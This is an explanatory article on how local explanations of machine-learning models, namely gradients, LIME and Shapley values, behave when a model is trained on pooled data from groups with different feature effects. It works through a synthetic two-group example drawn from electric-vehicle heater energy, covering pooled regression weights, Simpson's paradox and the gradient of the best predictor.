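# Local explanations of models trained on heterogeneous populations

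## Local explanations and populations in which effects differ

A local explanation of a machine-learning model gives each input variable, or "feature", a score for how much it mattered to the model's output in one case. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour over all cases. People use local explanations to decide whether to trust a prediction, to find faults in a model and, often, to learn about the process that produced the data. Local explanations are less reliable for this last purpose when the data mix several groups in which the same features have different effects.

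For example, in *Forecasting Auxiliary Energy Consumption for Electric Heavy-Duty Vehicles*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2023) tried to predict how much energy the heaters of 62 electric trucks would use on each trip. Experts sorted the trucks into four fleets by usage and operating conditions. The trips in one fleet scattered so differently from the rest that the researchers judged a line fitted to that fleet alone would have a very different slope and intercept from a line fitted to all the trucks. They anonymised the plotted features for confidentiality, so it is not public which conditions matter in which fleet.

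Other work on vehicle heating suggests how such differences can arise. Ramesh Babu, Sebben and colleagues (2025), in *Heating load reduction strategies for cabin and battery climatization in electric trucks*, simulated a 20-tonne truck that drove off after twelve hours of parking. Its auxiliary systems drew about 1.8 kW on average at 10 °C and about 9 kW at −20 °C, and most of the rise came from heating the cabin and the battery. The battery heater ran only if the battery pack started the trip below 15 °C. The battery of a truck parked outdoors through a freezing night will fall below that threshold, while the battery of a truck that has just finished another run may well not, so a colder day probably raises the two trucks' energy use by different amounts. Rehm, Krost and colleagues (2025), in *Optimized Cabin Heating Strategy for Battery Electric CEP Vehicles*, point out that the doors of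 parcel vans open frequently during deliveries, which affects both the energy demand and the comfort of the cabin. In a fleet of such vans, heater energy might track the number of stops more closely than the outdoor temperature.

Suppose a company trains one model on pooled trips from its long-haul trucks and parcel vans, then asks why the model predicted high heater use for one van on a particular morning. "Because it was cold" could be the wrong answer for this van even if it is right for most vehicles in the data.

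In general terms, each case i (here, a trip) belongs to one of several groups. Group k makes up a share π_k of all cases, and the shares add up to 1. Within group k the features follow some distribution, and the outcome y depends on them like this:

y = a_k + β_k·x + noise

Here x is the list of feature values, a_k is a constant, and β_k is the group's *effect vector*. For each feature, β_k gives the change in the outcome when that feature rises by one unit and the others stay fixed. The product β_k·x is the sum of the feature values, each multiplied by its entry in β_k. The group shares, feature distributions and effect vectors together make up the *generating model*. The analyst normally sees x and y, but not the effect vectors or the group each case belongs to.

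Fan and colleagues count a population as heterogeneous if either the feature distributions or the relation between features and outcome differ across its parts. Only a difference in the relation makes explanations go wrong in the way discussed here. If two fleets drive in different weather, but start from the same a_k and each degree of cold affects them equally, one set of coefficients fits both.

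A group in this set-up is a set of cases, which need not be a set of vehicles. In *Online Learning for Energy Consumption Forecasting in Heavy-Duty Electric Vehicles*, Fan, Wang and Nowaczyk followed a single truck for a few weeks and found that on most trips its auxiliary consumption was higher and less certain at the start, then settled. Different stretches of one trip might therefore belong to different groups. The straight-line relation within each group is also a simplification. In the simulation by Ramesh Babu and colleagues, the auxiliary load was lowest at 10 °C and rose again at 20 °C, where the compressor had to dry the cabin air and cool the batteries.

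### Gradients, LIME and Shapley values

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, illustrate a local explanation with a model that predicts flu for a patient. The explanation is a short list of weighted symptoms, in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it. Many methods can produce such a list, and *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (2019) gives gradients, LIME and Shapley values as examples.

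The *gradient* is the list of the model's partial derivatives at a given case. For each feature, it gives the rate at which the output changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed it as an explanation for classifiers, where the output is the probability of a class. They argued that a local view can reveal peculiarities that cancel out in a global one. In one demonstration, a classifier used measurements of iris flowers to separate *Iris versicolor* from a single class containing both *Iris setosa* and *Iris virginica*. The classifier returned only a label, so they first fitted a smooth approximation to it and took the gradient of that. The explanation for *setosa* was that its petals are smaller than those of *versicolor*, while the explanation for *virginica*,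 which had the same class label as *setosa*, was that its petals are larger.

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced *LIME* (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which needs no derivatives, only the ability to run the model on new inputs. The analyst generates artificial cases around the one to explain, runs the model on each and records its output. Each artificial case gets a weight that shrinks with its distance D from the original, for example exp(−D²/σ²), where σ is a neighbourhood width that the analyst has to choose. The analyst then fits a linear model with only a few features to the recorded outputs, using the weights so that nearby cases count most. This linear model is called the *surrogate*, and its coefficients are the explanation. The surrogate approximates the model's outputs, not the observed outcomes, and the approximation only has to be good near the chosen case.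 Ribeiro and colleagues note that a feature that matters globally may not matter locally, and the reverse.

*Shapley values* come from cooperative game theory, and Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on them. Start with no knowledge of the case at all. The best guess at the model's output is then its average, which they call the base value. Now reveal the case's features one at a time. Each new value shifts the expected output, and after the last one the expectation equals the actual prediction. The size of a feature's shift can depend on what came before it, so the Shapley value is the feature's average shift over all possible orders. In symbols, with p features and v(S) for the expected output when only the features in the set S are known, the score of feature j is

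φ_j = Σ_S [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] · [ v(S with j added) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over all sets S that leave out j. With three features there are six orders. The formula gives a weight of 1/3 to the shift when j comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 for each of the two ways of coming second. To compute v(S), one also has to decide which cases supply values for the features still unknown; these cases are the *reference population*. The base value and the scores always add up to the prediction. Lundberg and Lee show that, once v is fixed, no other additive scores have this property while also giving zero to absent features and never lowering a feature's score when the model changes so that the feature adds at least as much as before.

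### Coefficients and contributions

These methods do not all measure the same thing. A *coefficient* is how much the output changes when the feature rises by one unit. A *contribution* is how much the feature's actual value added to a particular prediction, compared with some baseline value. In a linear model with coefficients β_j, the contribution of feature j against a baseline of zero is β_j·x_j, where x_j is the feature's value. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) treats that product as one reasonable local score for linear models.

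A feature's effect per unit and its contribution to a prediction can rank features in opposite orders, and both rankings can be correct. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) uses a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05 times a first investment plus 10 times a second. For deciding where to put the next dollar, the coefficients give the right ranking, since a dollar adds almost ten times as much in the second investment as in the first. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first ranks higher as a source of the predicted $115,000, because it contributes $105,000 and the second contributes $10,000.

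A feature's contribution also depends on the baseline. Features are commonly compared with their average instead of with zero, which makes the contribution β_j·(x_j − average of x_j). *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values* (2021) traces this quantity to Achen (1982) under the name "situational importance", and Lundberg and Lee show that it is the Shapley value for a linear model with independent features. (The base value is the average prediction. Lundberg and Lee give the model's intercept instead, which is correct only if the feature averages, each multiplied by its coefficient, sum to zero.) A feature at its average value therefore contributes zero, however large its coefficient. For example, on a day of average temperature, temperature contributes nothing to a linear model's prediction of heater energy, even if each degree changes the prediction a lot.

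Unlike Shapley values, which are contributions, gradients are coefficients. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) notes that one must multiply a gradient by the input to estimate a change in the output. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) calls plain gradients unsuitable for explaining individual effects. In its regression example, gradients gave each linear feature a score close to one, whatever the feature's value.

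LIME scores can be either contributions or effects per unit, depending on the settings. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, describe the default for tabular data, which cuts each feature into four bins at its quartiles. The surrogate then uses only a yes-or-no variable for each feature, which records whether the artificial case falls into the same bin as the original. If a feature has a value of 2 and its top quarter begins at 0.67, the LIME score compares values above 0.67 with values below it, which is closer to a contribution than to an effect per unit. If the user turns the binning off, the score is an ordinary slope. Shapley values explain how far a prediction lies from the global average, whereas LIME explains how far it lies from a local average.

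The terms "local" and "global" can mislead because papers use them in two senses. Ancona and colleagues call coefficients "local" and contributions "global", and *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* follows them. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) uses the more usual sense, in which anything about a single prediction is local and anything about the model as a whole is global. In that sense, both coefficients and contributions can be local. An effect vector consists of coefficients, so it should be compared with coefficients. A list of contributions can differ from it without containing any error.

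### The running example

A small artificial population makes it possible to check explanations against a known truth. It has two groups and three features.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 80% | 20% |
| x1 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| x2 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 | normal, mean 0, variance 1 |
| x3 | normal, mean −3, variance 1 | normal, mean +3, variance 1 |
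| Outcome y | 2·x1 | 2·x2 |
| Effect vector | (2, 0, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

The features are independent within each group, the constants a_k are zero, and there is no noise. In the vehicle example, x1 could be how cold it is outside, x2 how often the doors open, and x3 a measurement that separates long-haul trucks from parcel vans, such as rescaled vehicle weight.

The feature x3 has a coefficient of zero in both groups, but it is a *switching feature* because its sign almost always indicates which effect vector applies. In each group, about one case in 740 has an x3 on the wrong side of zero. Amoukou and Brunel analyse a model of the same kind, in which the output depends on one pair of features when another feature is at or below zero, and on a different pair when that feature is above zero.

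The running example is x = (2, 1, 3), a member of group B. Its outcome is 2·1 = 2, whereas group A's effect vector would have given 2·2 = 4. Because x2 is 1 and averages 0, its coefficient and its contribution are both 2, so the effect vector (0, 2, 0) is also the correct list of contributions within group B. But x1 is 2, so any coefficient that a model wrongly gives it doubles when converted into a contribution. The right score for x3 is less obvious, because x3 has no effect within either group but determines which of the other two features affects the outcome.

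An analyst has the features and outcomes of many such cases, but no record of whether each belongs to group A or B. The analyst trains a model and asks for a local explanation of its prediction at (2, 1, 3). Will the explanation put the weight on x2, as group B's effect vector does, or on x1, which drives the outcome in four out of five cases? Which choices in fitting the model and setting up the explanation determine the answer?

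## What one pooled model reports when groups differ

The simplest approach is to fit one linear regression to all the cases. In the running example, this pooled model has coefficients of 1.6 for x1, 0.4 for x2 and zero for x3, and it applies them to both groups. An explanation of its prediction at (2, 1, 3) therefore puts most of the weight on x1, which has no effect on that case. The coefficients come from a formula that holds for any mixture of groups with linear effects.

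### Deriving the pooled coefficients

Least squares chooses the constant and the coefficients that make the average squared gap between prediction and outcome as small as possible. If there are enough cases for sampling error not to matter, the coefficients are

β_pool = Var(x)⁻¹ · Cov(x, y)

With one feature, this is the covariance of the feature and the outcome divided by the feature's variance. With several features, Var(x) is the matrix of their variances and covariances, Cov(x, y) lists each feature's covariance with the outcome, and a matrix inverse replaces the division.

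When the population consists of groups, both quantities split in two, because a covariance over the whole population equals the average covariance inside the groups plus the covariance of the group means. Let S_k be the covariance matrix of the features inside group k. If the noise is unrelated to the features, the outcome in group k varies with the features only through β_k, so their covariance there is S_k β_k. Then

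Var(x) = Σ π_k S_k + B

Cov(x, y) = Σ π_k S_k β_k + c

and the pooled coefficients are

β_pool = (Σ π_k S_k + B)⁻¹ (Σ π_k S_k β_k + c)

Here B is the covariance matrix of the groups' feature means, and c is the covariance of those feature means with the groups' mean outcomes. Both count each group in proportion to its share π_k. (The matrix B has no connection with group B of the running example.)

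If all groups have the same feature means, B and c are zero and only the sums over S_k remain, so the result is a weighted average of the effect vectors. With one feature, the weight of group k is proportional to π_k times the variance of the feature in that group. Larger groups get more weight because they supply more cases, and so do groups in which the feature varies more, because cases far from the mean have the most influence on the slope of a fitted line.

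The spread of a group's features can affect its weight in the pooled model as much as its size does. Suppose the effect vectors and group shares stayed the same, but x1 and x2 had a standard deviation of 2 in group B instead of 1, giving a variance of 4. Group B would then have a weight of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the same as group A's 0.8 × 1, and the pooled coefficients would be (1, 1, 0). For a yes-or-no feature, the variance is largest when half the cases in a group have it, so groups with an even split get the most weight per case. *Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* (2024) describes this pattern for ordinary least squares (OLS) regressions that estimate the effect of a treatment.

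Economists know this result well from panel data, which are repeated observations of the same people, firms or countries. Juodis and Weidner (2026) review the one-feature case, which they credit to Angrist (1998), in *Factor-Augmented Panel Regressions and Variance-Weighted Treatment Effects*. Their regressions first subtract each unit's average from its data, which removes B and c and leaves only the weighted average. With one feature, the weights are never negative and add up to one, so the pooled slope lies between the smallest and largest true slopes.

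If the feature means do differ, the pooled model also follows the trend from one group's average to the next. With one feature, the formula becomes

pooled slope = w · (within-group slope) + (1 − w) · (between-group slope)

where w is the share of the feature's variance that lies inside the groups, the within-group slope is the weighted average above, and the between-group slope is c divided by B. *Elliptical Insights* (2013) demonstrates geometrically that the pooled slope lies between the other two. The further apart the groups are, compared with the spread inside them, the less the pooled slope depends on any effect vector.

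### Effects that leak from one feature to another

With several features, the weights are matrices, so a feature's coefficient can depend on the effects of other features. Suppose there are two equally large groups and two features, all with mean 0 and variance 1. In the first group, the features are uncorrelated and neither has any effect. In the second, their correlation is 0.8, x2 has an effect of 2 and x1 has none. Because all the group means are zero, B and c drop out, and the formula gives pooled coefficients of about 0.48 for x1 and 0.81 for x2. The model gives x1 a sizeable coefficient although x1 has no effect in either group. This happens because the model uses a single x2 coefficient for both groups, which is too small for the second group, and x1 partly compensates because it is correlated with x2 there.

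Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2021), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, call this contamination bias. They derive it for experiments with more than one treatment, where each treatment's coefficient also includes the other treatments' effects, with weights that sum to zero. According to Juodis and Weidner, the bias disappears if the features are uncorrelated within every group, or if the effects of the other features are the same in every group. It also disappears if all groups have the same covariance matrix, since the matrix weights then reduce to the group shares.

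The bias can be small in practice. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues re-analysed Project STAR, a trial that randomly assigned students to small classes, classes with a teaching aide or ordinary classes. The effects varied enough between schools to allow sizeable contamination, but the actual contamination was probably minimal because the variation was largely unrelated to the weights.

### The running example

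In the running example, the features are independent inside each group, so no effect leaks from one feature to another. All the variances inside the groups are 1, so the effect vectors get weights of 0.8 and 0.2:

0.8 · (2, 0, 0) + 0.2 · (0, 2, 0) = (1.6, 0.4, 0)

The group means differ only in x3, where they are 6 apart. This difference adds 0.8 · 0.2 · 6² = 5.76 to the variance of x3. But the outcome averages zero in both groups, so c is zero and the coefficient on x3 is zero. The constant is also zero.

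R² measures how well this model fits. It is one minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the outcome. In group A the outcome is 2·x1, so the error is 0.4·x1 − 0.4·x2, with a variance of 0.32. In group B the outcome is 2·x2, so the error is 1.6·x2 − 1.6·x1, with a variance of 5.12.

| | All cases | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the outcome | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Mean squared error | 1.28 | 0.32 | 5.12 |
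| R² | 0.68 | 0.92 | −0.28 |

The negative R² means that the model predicts worse for members of group B than a constant guess of zero would. This population has no noise, so all of the error comes from using one set of coefficients for two groups, and collecting more trips would not reduce it. An analyst who cannot tell the groups apart sees only the overall R² of 0.68, which looks respectable for operational data, and might well attribute the unexplained 32% of the variance to noise.

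At (2, 1, 3) the model predicts 1.6·2 + 0.4·1 = 3.6. The true outcome is 2, but the model treats the case mostly as a member of group A, whose effect vector would give 4.

### A slope with the wrong sign

So far the pooled coefficients have been averages of true effects, but a pooled coefficient can also have the opposite sign to the effect in every group. This is one form of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relation between two variables that holds inside each group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. According to *De-paradox Tree* (Teng and Lin, 2026), Karl Pearson and colleagues described the phenomenon in 1899. It is named after Edward Simpson, who wrote about it in 1951.

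A reversal needs only one feature. Take two equally large groups in which the outcome falls by 1 whenever the feature rises by 1. The feature has a variance of 1 in each group. In the first group the feature and the outcome both average 0, and in the second they both average 6. The covariance inside the groups is −1. The group means are 6 apart in both directions, so B and c are both 0.5 · 0.5 · 6 · 6 = 9, and

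pooled slope = (−1 + 9) / (1 + 9) = 0.8

The within-group slope is −1, the between-group slope is +1, and 90% of the feature's variance lies between the groups. The pooled slope is therefore 0.1 · (−1) + 0.9 · 1 = 0.8 again. The two terms would cancel if the group means were only 2 apart, and the pooled slope is positive for any wider gap.

Without noise, this model has an R² of 0.64 over all cases, not much less than in the running example, but its R² within each group is −2.6. It predicts fairly well which group has the higher outcomes but gets the direction of change within the groups wrong.

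*Can you Trust the Trend?* (Alipourfard, Fennell and Lerman, 2018) derives two conditions that any such reversal must meet. The mix of groups must change with the feature, and the expected outcome at a given feature value must differ between groups. Both conditions hold here, since high feature values come mostly from the second group, and at a feature value of 3 the outcome is −3 in the first group and 9 in the second.

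Alipourfard and colleagues also retell an example from Vaupel and Yashin. The longer people have been out of prison, the lower the rate at which they return. This decline would appear even if nobody became less criminal with age, provided that some former prisoners never reoffended and the rest always did, because those who reoffend leave the population under study.

In the running example, x1 and x2 have the same distribution in both groups, so the mix of groups does not change with them and their coefficients cannot reverse. The mix does change with x3, but this has no effect as long as both groups have the same average outcome. If group B instead had a constant a_k of 5, as if parcel vans used 5 more units of heater energy on every trip, c would be 0.8 · 0.2 · 6 · 5 = 4.8 for x3, and its coefficient would be 4.8 / 6.76, or about 0.71. The pooled model would then give x3 a positive effect,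 although changing x3 within either group does not change the outcome. *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data* (Yang, Pei and colleagues, 2025), which like the work of Alipourfard and colleagues presents a way to search data for reversals, lists this variant as Yule's association paradox.

Teng and Lin distinguish cases where a third variable influences both the feature and the outcome from cases where the feature has different effects in different groups. The two are easy to confuse. Their example of the first is a job-training programme whose participants earned less than non-participants overall, but more within both the Black and non-Black groups. Black people had lower incomes because of social disadvantage, and they were more likely to join.

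The reversal calculated above is of the first kind, because both groups have the same slope of −1 and differ only in their constants, 0 and 12. An analyst who knew the groups could add an indicator for them to the regression and get a slope of −1. In the running example, the effects themselves differ, so adding a group indicator would leave the coefficients at (1.6, 0.4, 0). Controlling for group membership therefore does not necessarily account for differing effects.

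A pooled regression can report the wrong sign even when each group has its own constant. *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (de Chaisemartin and D'Haultfœuille, 2018) shows that in regressions with a constant for each group and each time period, the coefficient may be negative even though the average effect is positive in every group and period. This can happen because some groups' effects can enter the coefficient with negative weights.

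### What an explainer does with a pooled linear model

If the pooled model is linear, we can easily check what each of the three local explanation methods returns and whether it recovers the right answer.

The gradient of 1.6·x1 + 0.4·x2 is (1.6, 0.4, 0) at every point because the function is linear.

LIME fits its surrogate to outputs that all lie exactly on one plane. If it uses the raw feature values, keeps all the features and doesn't penalise large coefficients, the surrogate can match the outputs exactly, and only with the coefficients 1.6, 0.4 and 0. The weights only affect how much each error counts, so they make no difference when there are no errors, and a narrow neighbourhood around the van gives the same surrogate as a wide one. If LIME first cuts the features into bins, the scores are on a different scale but still come from the same plane.

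The pooled model's Shapley values at (2, 1, 3), measured from the feature averages, are 1.6·2 = 3.2 for x1, 0.4·1 = 0.4 for x2 and 0 for x3. The correct contributions inside group B are 0, 2 and 0. Using only group B as the reference population would not correct the Shapley values, because x1 and x2 average zero there too and x3 has no coefficient in the pooled model.

Shapley values vary from case to case only because the feature values vary. The score of x1 is larger in absolute value than the score of x2 whenever x2 is less than four times as far from zero as x1, which is true of about 84% of cases in each group. In all such cases in group B, the wrong feature is ranked as most important.

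In each case the explainer describes the model correctly. The model predicts 1.6 more for every unit of x1, for vans as much as for trucks, so any explainer that gave x2 the higher coefficient here would be misreporting the model. The analyst introduced the error by fitting one set of coefficients to both groups. Tests of whether an explanation matches the model cannot detect that error, and neither can a benchmark that takes a pooled model's coefficients as the truth.

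Fan and colleagues say that explanation methods such as LIME and SHAP give misleading results on heterogeneous populations. For a pooled linear model, the fault seems to lie in the model rather than the explanation method. Their own remedy also changes the model, since they train a separate regression for each cluster and then apply ordinary LIME.

Errors in an explanation are harder to trace when the model is more flexible. Fan and colleagues built artificial data in which the centres of the groups lie along one line while the cases around each centre follow a different slope. They then trained a random forest on all the groups together. A random forest averages many decision trees, so it need not have the same slope everywhere. For one test case, LIME ranked a feature of pure random noise as the most influential. The LIME scores alone do not show whether the forest had come to depend on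 the noise or the surrogate had approximated the forest badly.

### When the average effect is the right answer

The pooled coefficients can be useful for describing the fleet as a whole. Suppose the company wants to know how much its heater energy would rise if every trip were one unit colder. In the running example, each unit of x1 adds 2 on 80% of the trips and nothing on the rest, so the average rise is 1.6 per trip, which equals the pooled coefficient. The company can use this number to budget the fleet's energy, even though no individual vehicle responds by 1.6.

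Pesaran and Smith (1995) give the general version of this defence in *Estimating Long-Run Relationships from Dynamic Heterogeneous Panels*. Pooling produces unbiased estimates of the mean coefficients if coefficients differ randomly across units and the outcome does not depend on its own past values.

"Randomly" is an important condition. Pesaran and Yang (2023), in *Estimation of Average Effects in Short T Heterogeneous Panels*, show that a pooled regression with a separate constant for each unit recovers the average effect if the units' slopes are unrelated to how much their features vary. Otherwise it is generally biased, however many units there are. They expect the two to be related in education, for example, where people who stand to gain more from schooling probably choose different amounts of it. Estimating a slope for each unit and taking the plain average avoids the bias, provided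 that each unit has enough observations. The earlier variation on the running example, in which x1 and x2 are more spread out in group B, has the same problem. The average effect vector there is still (1.6, 0.4, 0), but the pooled model's is (1, 1, 0), which doesn't match any group's effect vector either.

An analyst who wants an average still has to decide which group to average over. *Who Is the Regression About?* (Farahat, 2026) uses 35,618 LinkedIn job postings to estimate how remote work relates to pay. After correcting for errors in the labels that marked jobs as remote, it estimates a pay gap of 0.12 to 0.13 log points for the jobs that were remote, and 0.20 to 0.21 for the others if they became remote (0.12 log points is about 13%). The regression coefficient was 0.14, but an average over all postings would have been close to 0.2 because most were not remote.

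The coefficient is so close to the figure for remote jobs because the rarer of the two conditions, treated or untreated, gets the larger weight, as *Interpreting OLS Estimands When Treatment Effects Are Heterogeneous* (Słoczyński, 2018) shows. This is compatible with the finding that large groups dominate a pooled model, because Słoczyński's two groups are the cases with and without the feature in question, not subpopulations with their own effect vectors.

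*Demystifying and avoiding the OLS "weighting problem"* argues that the regression's weighted average is not usually of direct interest. It says analysts should treat differing effects as a sign that the model is misspecified, and change the model instead of trying to interpret its coefficient.

The argument for pooling is stronger when data are scarce. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that, for a single yes-or-no treatment and equally large noise everywhere, the regression's weights allow the most precise estimate. If effects differ only a little, a pooled estimate can also be closer to each unit's true effects than an estimate from that unit's own data. *Validating Approximate Slope Homogeneity in Large Panels* (2022) has an example with 50 units, 20 observations of each and two slopes per unit. The pairs of true slopes lie on a circle of radius R, so R measures how much the units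 differ. The mean squared error of the pooled estimate is about R², while that of separate estimates does not depend on R. The two are equal when R is about 0.3, and below that pooling is more accurate for individual units. Pooling has no such advantage in the running example, because there is no noise and a separate regression for each group would recover its effect vector exactly from a handful of cases.

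## Deciding what an explanation should match

SHAP's ranking of x1 above x2 for the van at (2, 1, 3) is correct for the pooled model but wrong for the van. This counts as a failure if the explanation should match the van rather than the model.

An explanation could try to match *the fitted model*, describing how the trained model's output changes near the case. It could instead try to match *the best predictor*, the function of the recorded features with the smallest possible average squared error. This function gives the average outcome among all cases with the same feature values. The explanation could also try to match *the effect vector* of the case's group.

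The fitted model can differ from the best predictor because the analyst chose an unsuitable type of model or had too little data. The best predictor can differ from the effect vector because the features do not determine which group a case belongs to. An explanation method can also misdescribe the fitted model, so it may be unclear whether the method or the model is at fault, as with Fan and colleagues' random forest. Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls this uncertainty the "blame problem".

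In the running example, the pooled linear model has an R² of 0.68, while the best predictor's is above 0.99. A more flexible model would come closer to the best predictor, but similar predictions do not guarantee similar slopes. Suppose a model equals the best predictor plus a small ripple of 0.01·sin(1000·x1). Its output is never off by more than 0.01, but its slope in x1 can be off by 10. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, use the best predictor as the link between a model and the world. They require that a small error in the model lead to only a small error in the answer. A raw gradient does not meet this requirement unless the model is also smooth.

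### The gradient of the best predictor

If we knew that a case belonged to group k, the best prediction would be a_k + β_k·x. Without that knowledge, the best prediction is an average over the groups:

f(x) = Σ p_k(x) · (a_k + β_k·x)

Here p_k(x) is the probability that a case with features x belongs to group k. It depends on the group's share of the population and on how common x is within the group. *Mixture of partially linear experts* (2024) describes a family of models with this structure, in which a "gating network" supplies the probabilities and "expert networks" supply the linear functions.

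Both factors in the sum depend on x, so the product rule gives the gradient two parts:

∇f(x) = Σ p_k(x) β_k + Σ (a_k + β_k·x) ∇p_k(x)

The sum on the left, the averaging term, is an average of the effect vectors weighted by the group probabilities at x. The sum on the right, the switching term, arises because a small change in x also changes the probability that the case belongs to each group. These probabilities add to one, so their gradients sum to zero, and the switching term depends only on differences between the groups' predictions. With two groups, it is the difference between their predictions multiplied by the gradient of one group's probability.

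Economists have a similar result for panel data. *Nonparametric Identification in Panels using Quantiles* (Chernozhukov, Fernandez-Val and colleagues, 2013) splits the derivative of an average outcome into the average individual effect and a "heterogeneity bias", which comes from the changing mix of individuals. If each individual appears in two periods, economists can remove the bias by looking at changes in the outcome among people whose features were the same both times. This requires that nothing else relevant shifts between the periods. The result is still an average over the people with those features, which need not be the effect for any one of them.

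In the running example, the probability of group B depends only on x3:

p_B = 1 / (1 + 4·exp(−6·x3))

The 4 is the ratio of the group shares, and the 6 is the distance between the groups' means of x3. The gradient of the best predictor is then

(2·p_A, 2·p_B, 12·p_A·p_B·(x2 − x1))

At (2, 1, 3), the probability of group A is about 6 in 100 million. The gradient is (0, 2, 0) to within a millionth, so it matches group B's effect vector. An analyst with a good enough model and an accurate way to compute its gradient would get the right answer for this van.

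At (2, 1, 0.231), the two groups are equally likely. The outcome would be 4 under group A's effect vector and 2 under group B's, so the best prediction is 3. The averaging term is (1, 1, 0) and the switching term is (0, 0, −3), so the full gradient is (1, 1, −3). Its largest entry in magnitude belongs to the third feature, which has no effect in either group.

Such cases are rare here. Only about 1% of the population has a probability of belonging to group B between 1% and 99%. This share depends on how well x3 separates the groups. If the group means of x3 were −1 and +1 instead of −3 and +3, about 78% of cases would fall in that range.

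### Whether the score of x3 is an error

The −3 correctly describes the best predictor. If x3 rises by 0.1 from 0.231, group B becomes more likely and the best prediction falls from 3 to about 2.71. But the slope is that steep only over a short distance. Raising x3 by a full unit lowers the prediction by only about 1, because by then the case almost certainly belongs to group B and the prediction cannot fall below 2.

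As a description of any vehicle's heater energy, the −3 is wrong. Both groups' effect vectors have a zero for x3.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give another reason to reject the score. In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, they argue that an explanation should assign importance to a feature only if the feature is statistically associated with the outcome. The outcome has a mean of 0 and a variance of 4 in both groups, so x3 alone provides no information about it. Any score for x3 is therefore a false positive by this test.

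The test seems too strict for a switching feature. *cc-Shapley* (Martin and Haufe, 2026) acknowledges that looking at features one at a time can miss interactions, and gives the example of an outcome that is the product of two coin flips. The paper codes the flips as 0 and 1, which makes each flip informative on its own, but the example works if the values are −1 and +1. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark, Wilming and Haufe, 2023) also accepts features linked to the outcome by construction. In one of its image tests, the class depends on whether two shapes have the same sign or opposite signs. Neither shape's sign predicts the class alone, but the paper counts the pixels of both as important. The feature x3 is important in much the same way, since it is useless alone but necessary for interpreting x1 and x2.

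Amoukou and Brunel use the coefficients that apply in a case's own region to define the correct local features, and separately list the features that mark the borders between regions. Reporting the averaging and switching terms separately would do something similar for the best predictor. Saying that cold and door openings each add 1 per unit on average, and that x3 affects which of them matters, is more useful than giving a ranking with x3 at the top.

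### When group membership is hidden

So far the analyst has had access to x3. Suppose the company never recorded it. The features x1 and x2 have the same distribution in both groups, so they carry no information about membership, and every vehicle has an 80% probability of belonging to group A. The switching term is zero and the best predictor is

f(x) = 0.8·2·x1 + 0.2·2·x2 = 1.6·x1 + 0.4·x2

This is the pooled linear model again, but now no model can do better with these features. Among vehicles with x1 = 2 and x2 = 1, 80% have an outcome of 4 and 20% have an outcome of 2, so the best single prediction is 3.6. A neural network trained on unlimited data would converge on the same function, and its R² would not exceed 0.68. No explanation of a predictor built on x1 and x2 can recover group B's effect vector, because the predictor gives the same output for a van and a truck with the same x1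 and x2.

The table compares the targets for a member of group B, using the pooled linear model as the fitted model.

| Case | Fitted model | Best predictor | Effect vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 3) | (1.6, 0.4, 0) | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (2, 1, 0.231) | (1.6, 0.4, 0) | (1, 1, −3) | (0, 2, 0) |
| (2, 1), x3 not recorded | (1.6, 0.4) | (1.6, 0.4) | (0, 2) |

A better model can fix the problem in the top row. In the other two rows, the best predictor would still differ from the effect vector, however good the model was. Freiesleben and colleagues argue more generally that no trained model can help answer a question if even the best predictor cannot. They add that a model with high error is not necessarily poor, because the features may contain too little information about the outcome.

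The practical options are to record a feature that separates the groups or to infer the groups from the observed outcomes, which takes a different kind of model.

### True to the model or true to the data

The best-known debate about targets is over how Shapley values should fill in the features that are still unknown. The *interventional* version draws their values from the reference population regardless of the known features, while the *observational* (or conditional) version draws them only from cases that match the known features. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) describes the interventional version as true to the model and the observational one as true to the data.

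One study compared interventional and observational Shapley values on a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, using health survey data on 25,535 people. The model did not include body mass index, so interventional Shapley values gave it a score of zero. Observational Shapley values gave it some credit because it correlates with features that the model did use.

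Earlier papers had argued that either the observational or the interventional Shapley value was better in general. Some critics objected that the observational version credits features the model ignores, and others that the interventional version runs the model on impossible combinations of features. Chen and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application. Their example of a case where the explanation should match the model is a bank that refuses someone a loan. They trained a model to predict default, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value, and set the top features to their averages one at a time. The predicted risk fell much further with the interventional ranking. However, this result was nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model the interventional Shapley value measures exactly how much the prediction changes when a feature is set to its average.

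One study of explanations meant to match the data used real measurements of gene activity from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. It fitted a Lasso regression, which tends to pick one feature from a correlated set and drop the rest. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes than the interventional one. But interventional scores did about as well when they explained an Elastic Net, a regression that spreads weight over correlated features, so changing the model can sometimes work as well as changing the explanation method. The Elastic Net took seconds to fit, whereas preparing the observational scores took six hours.

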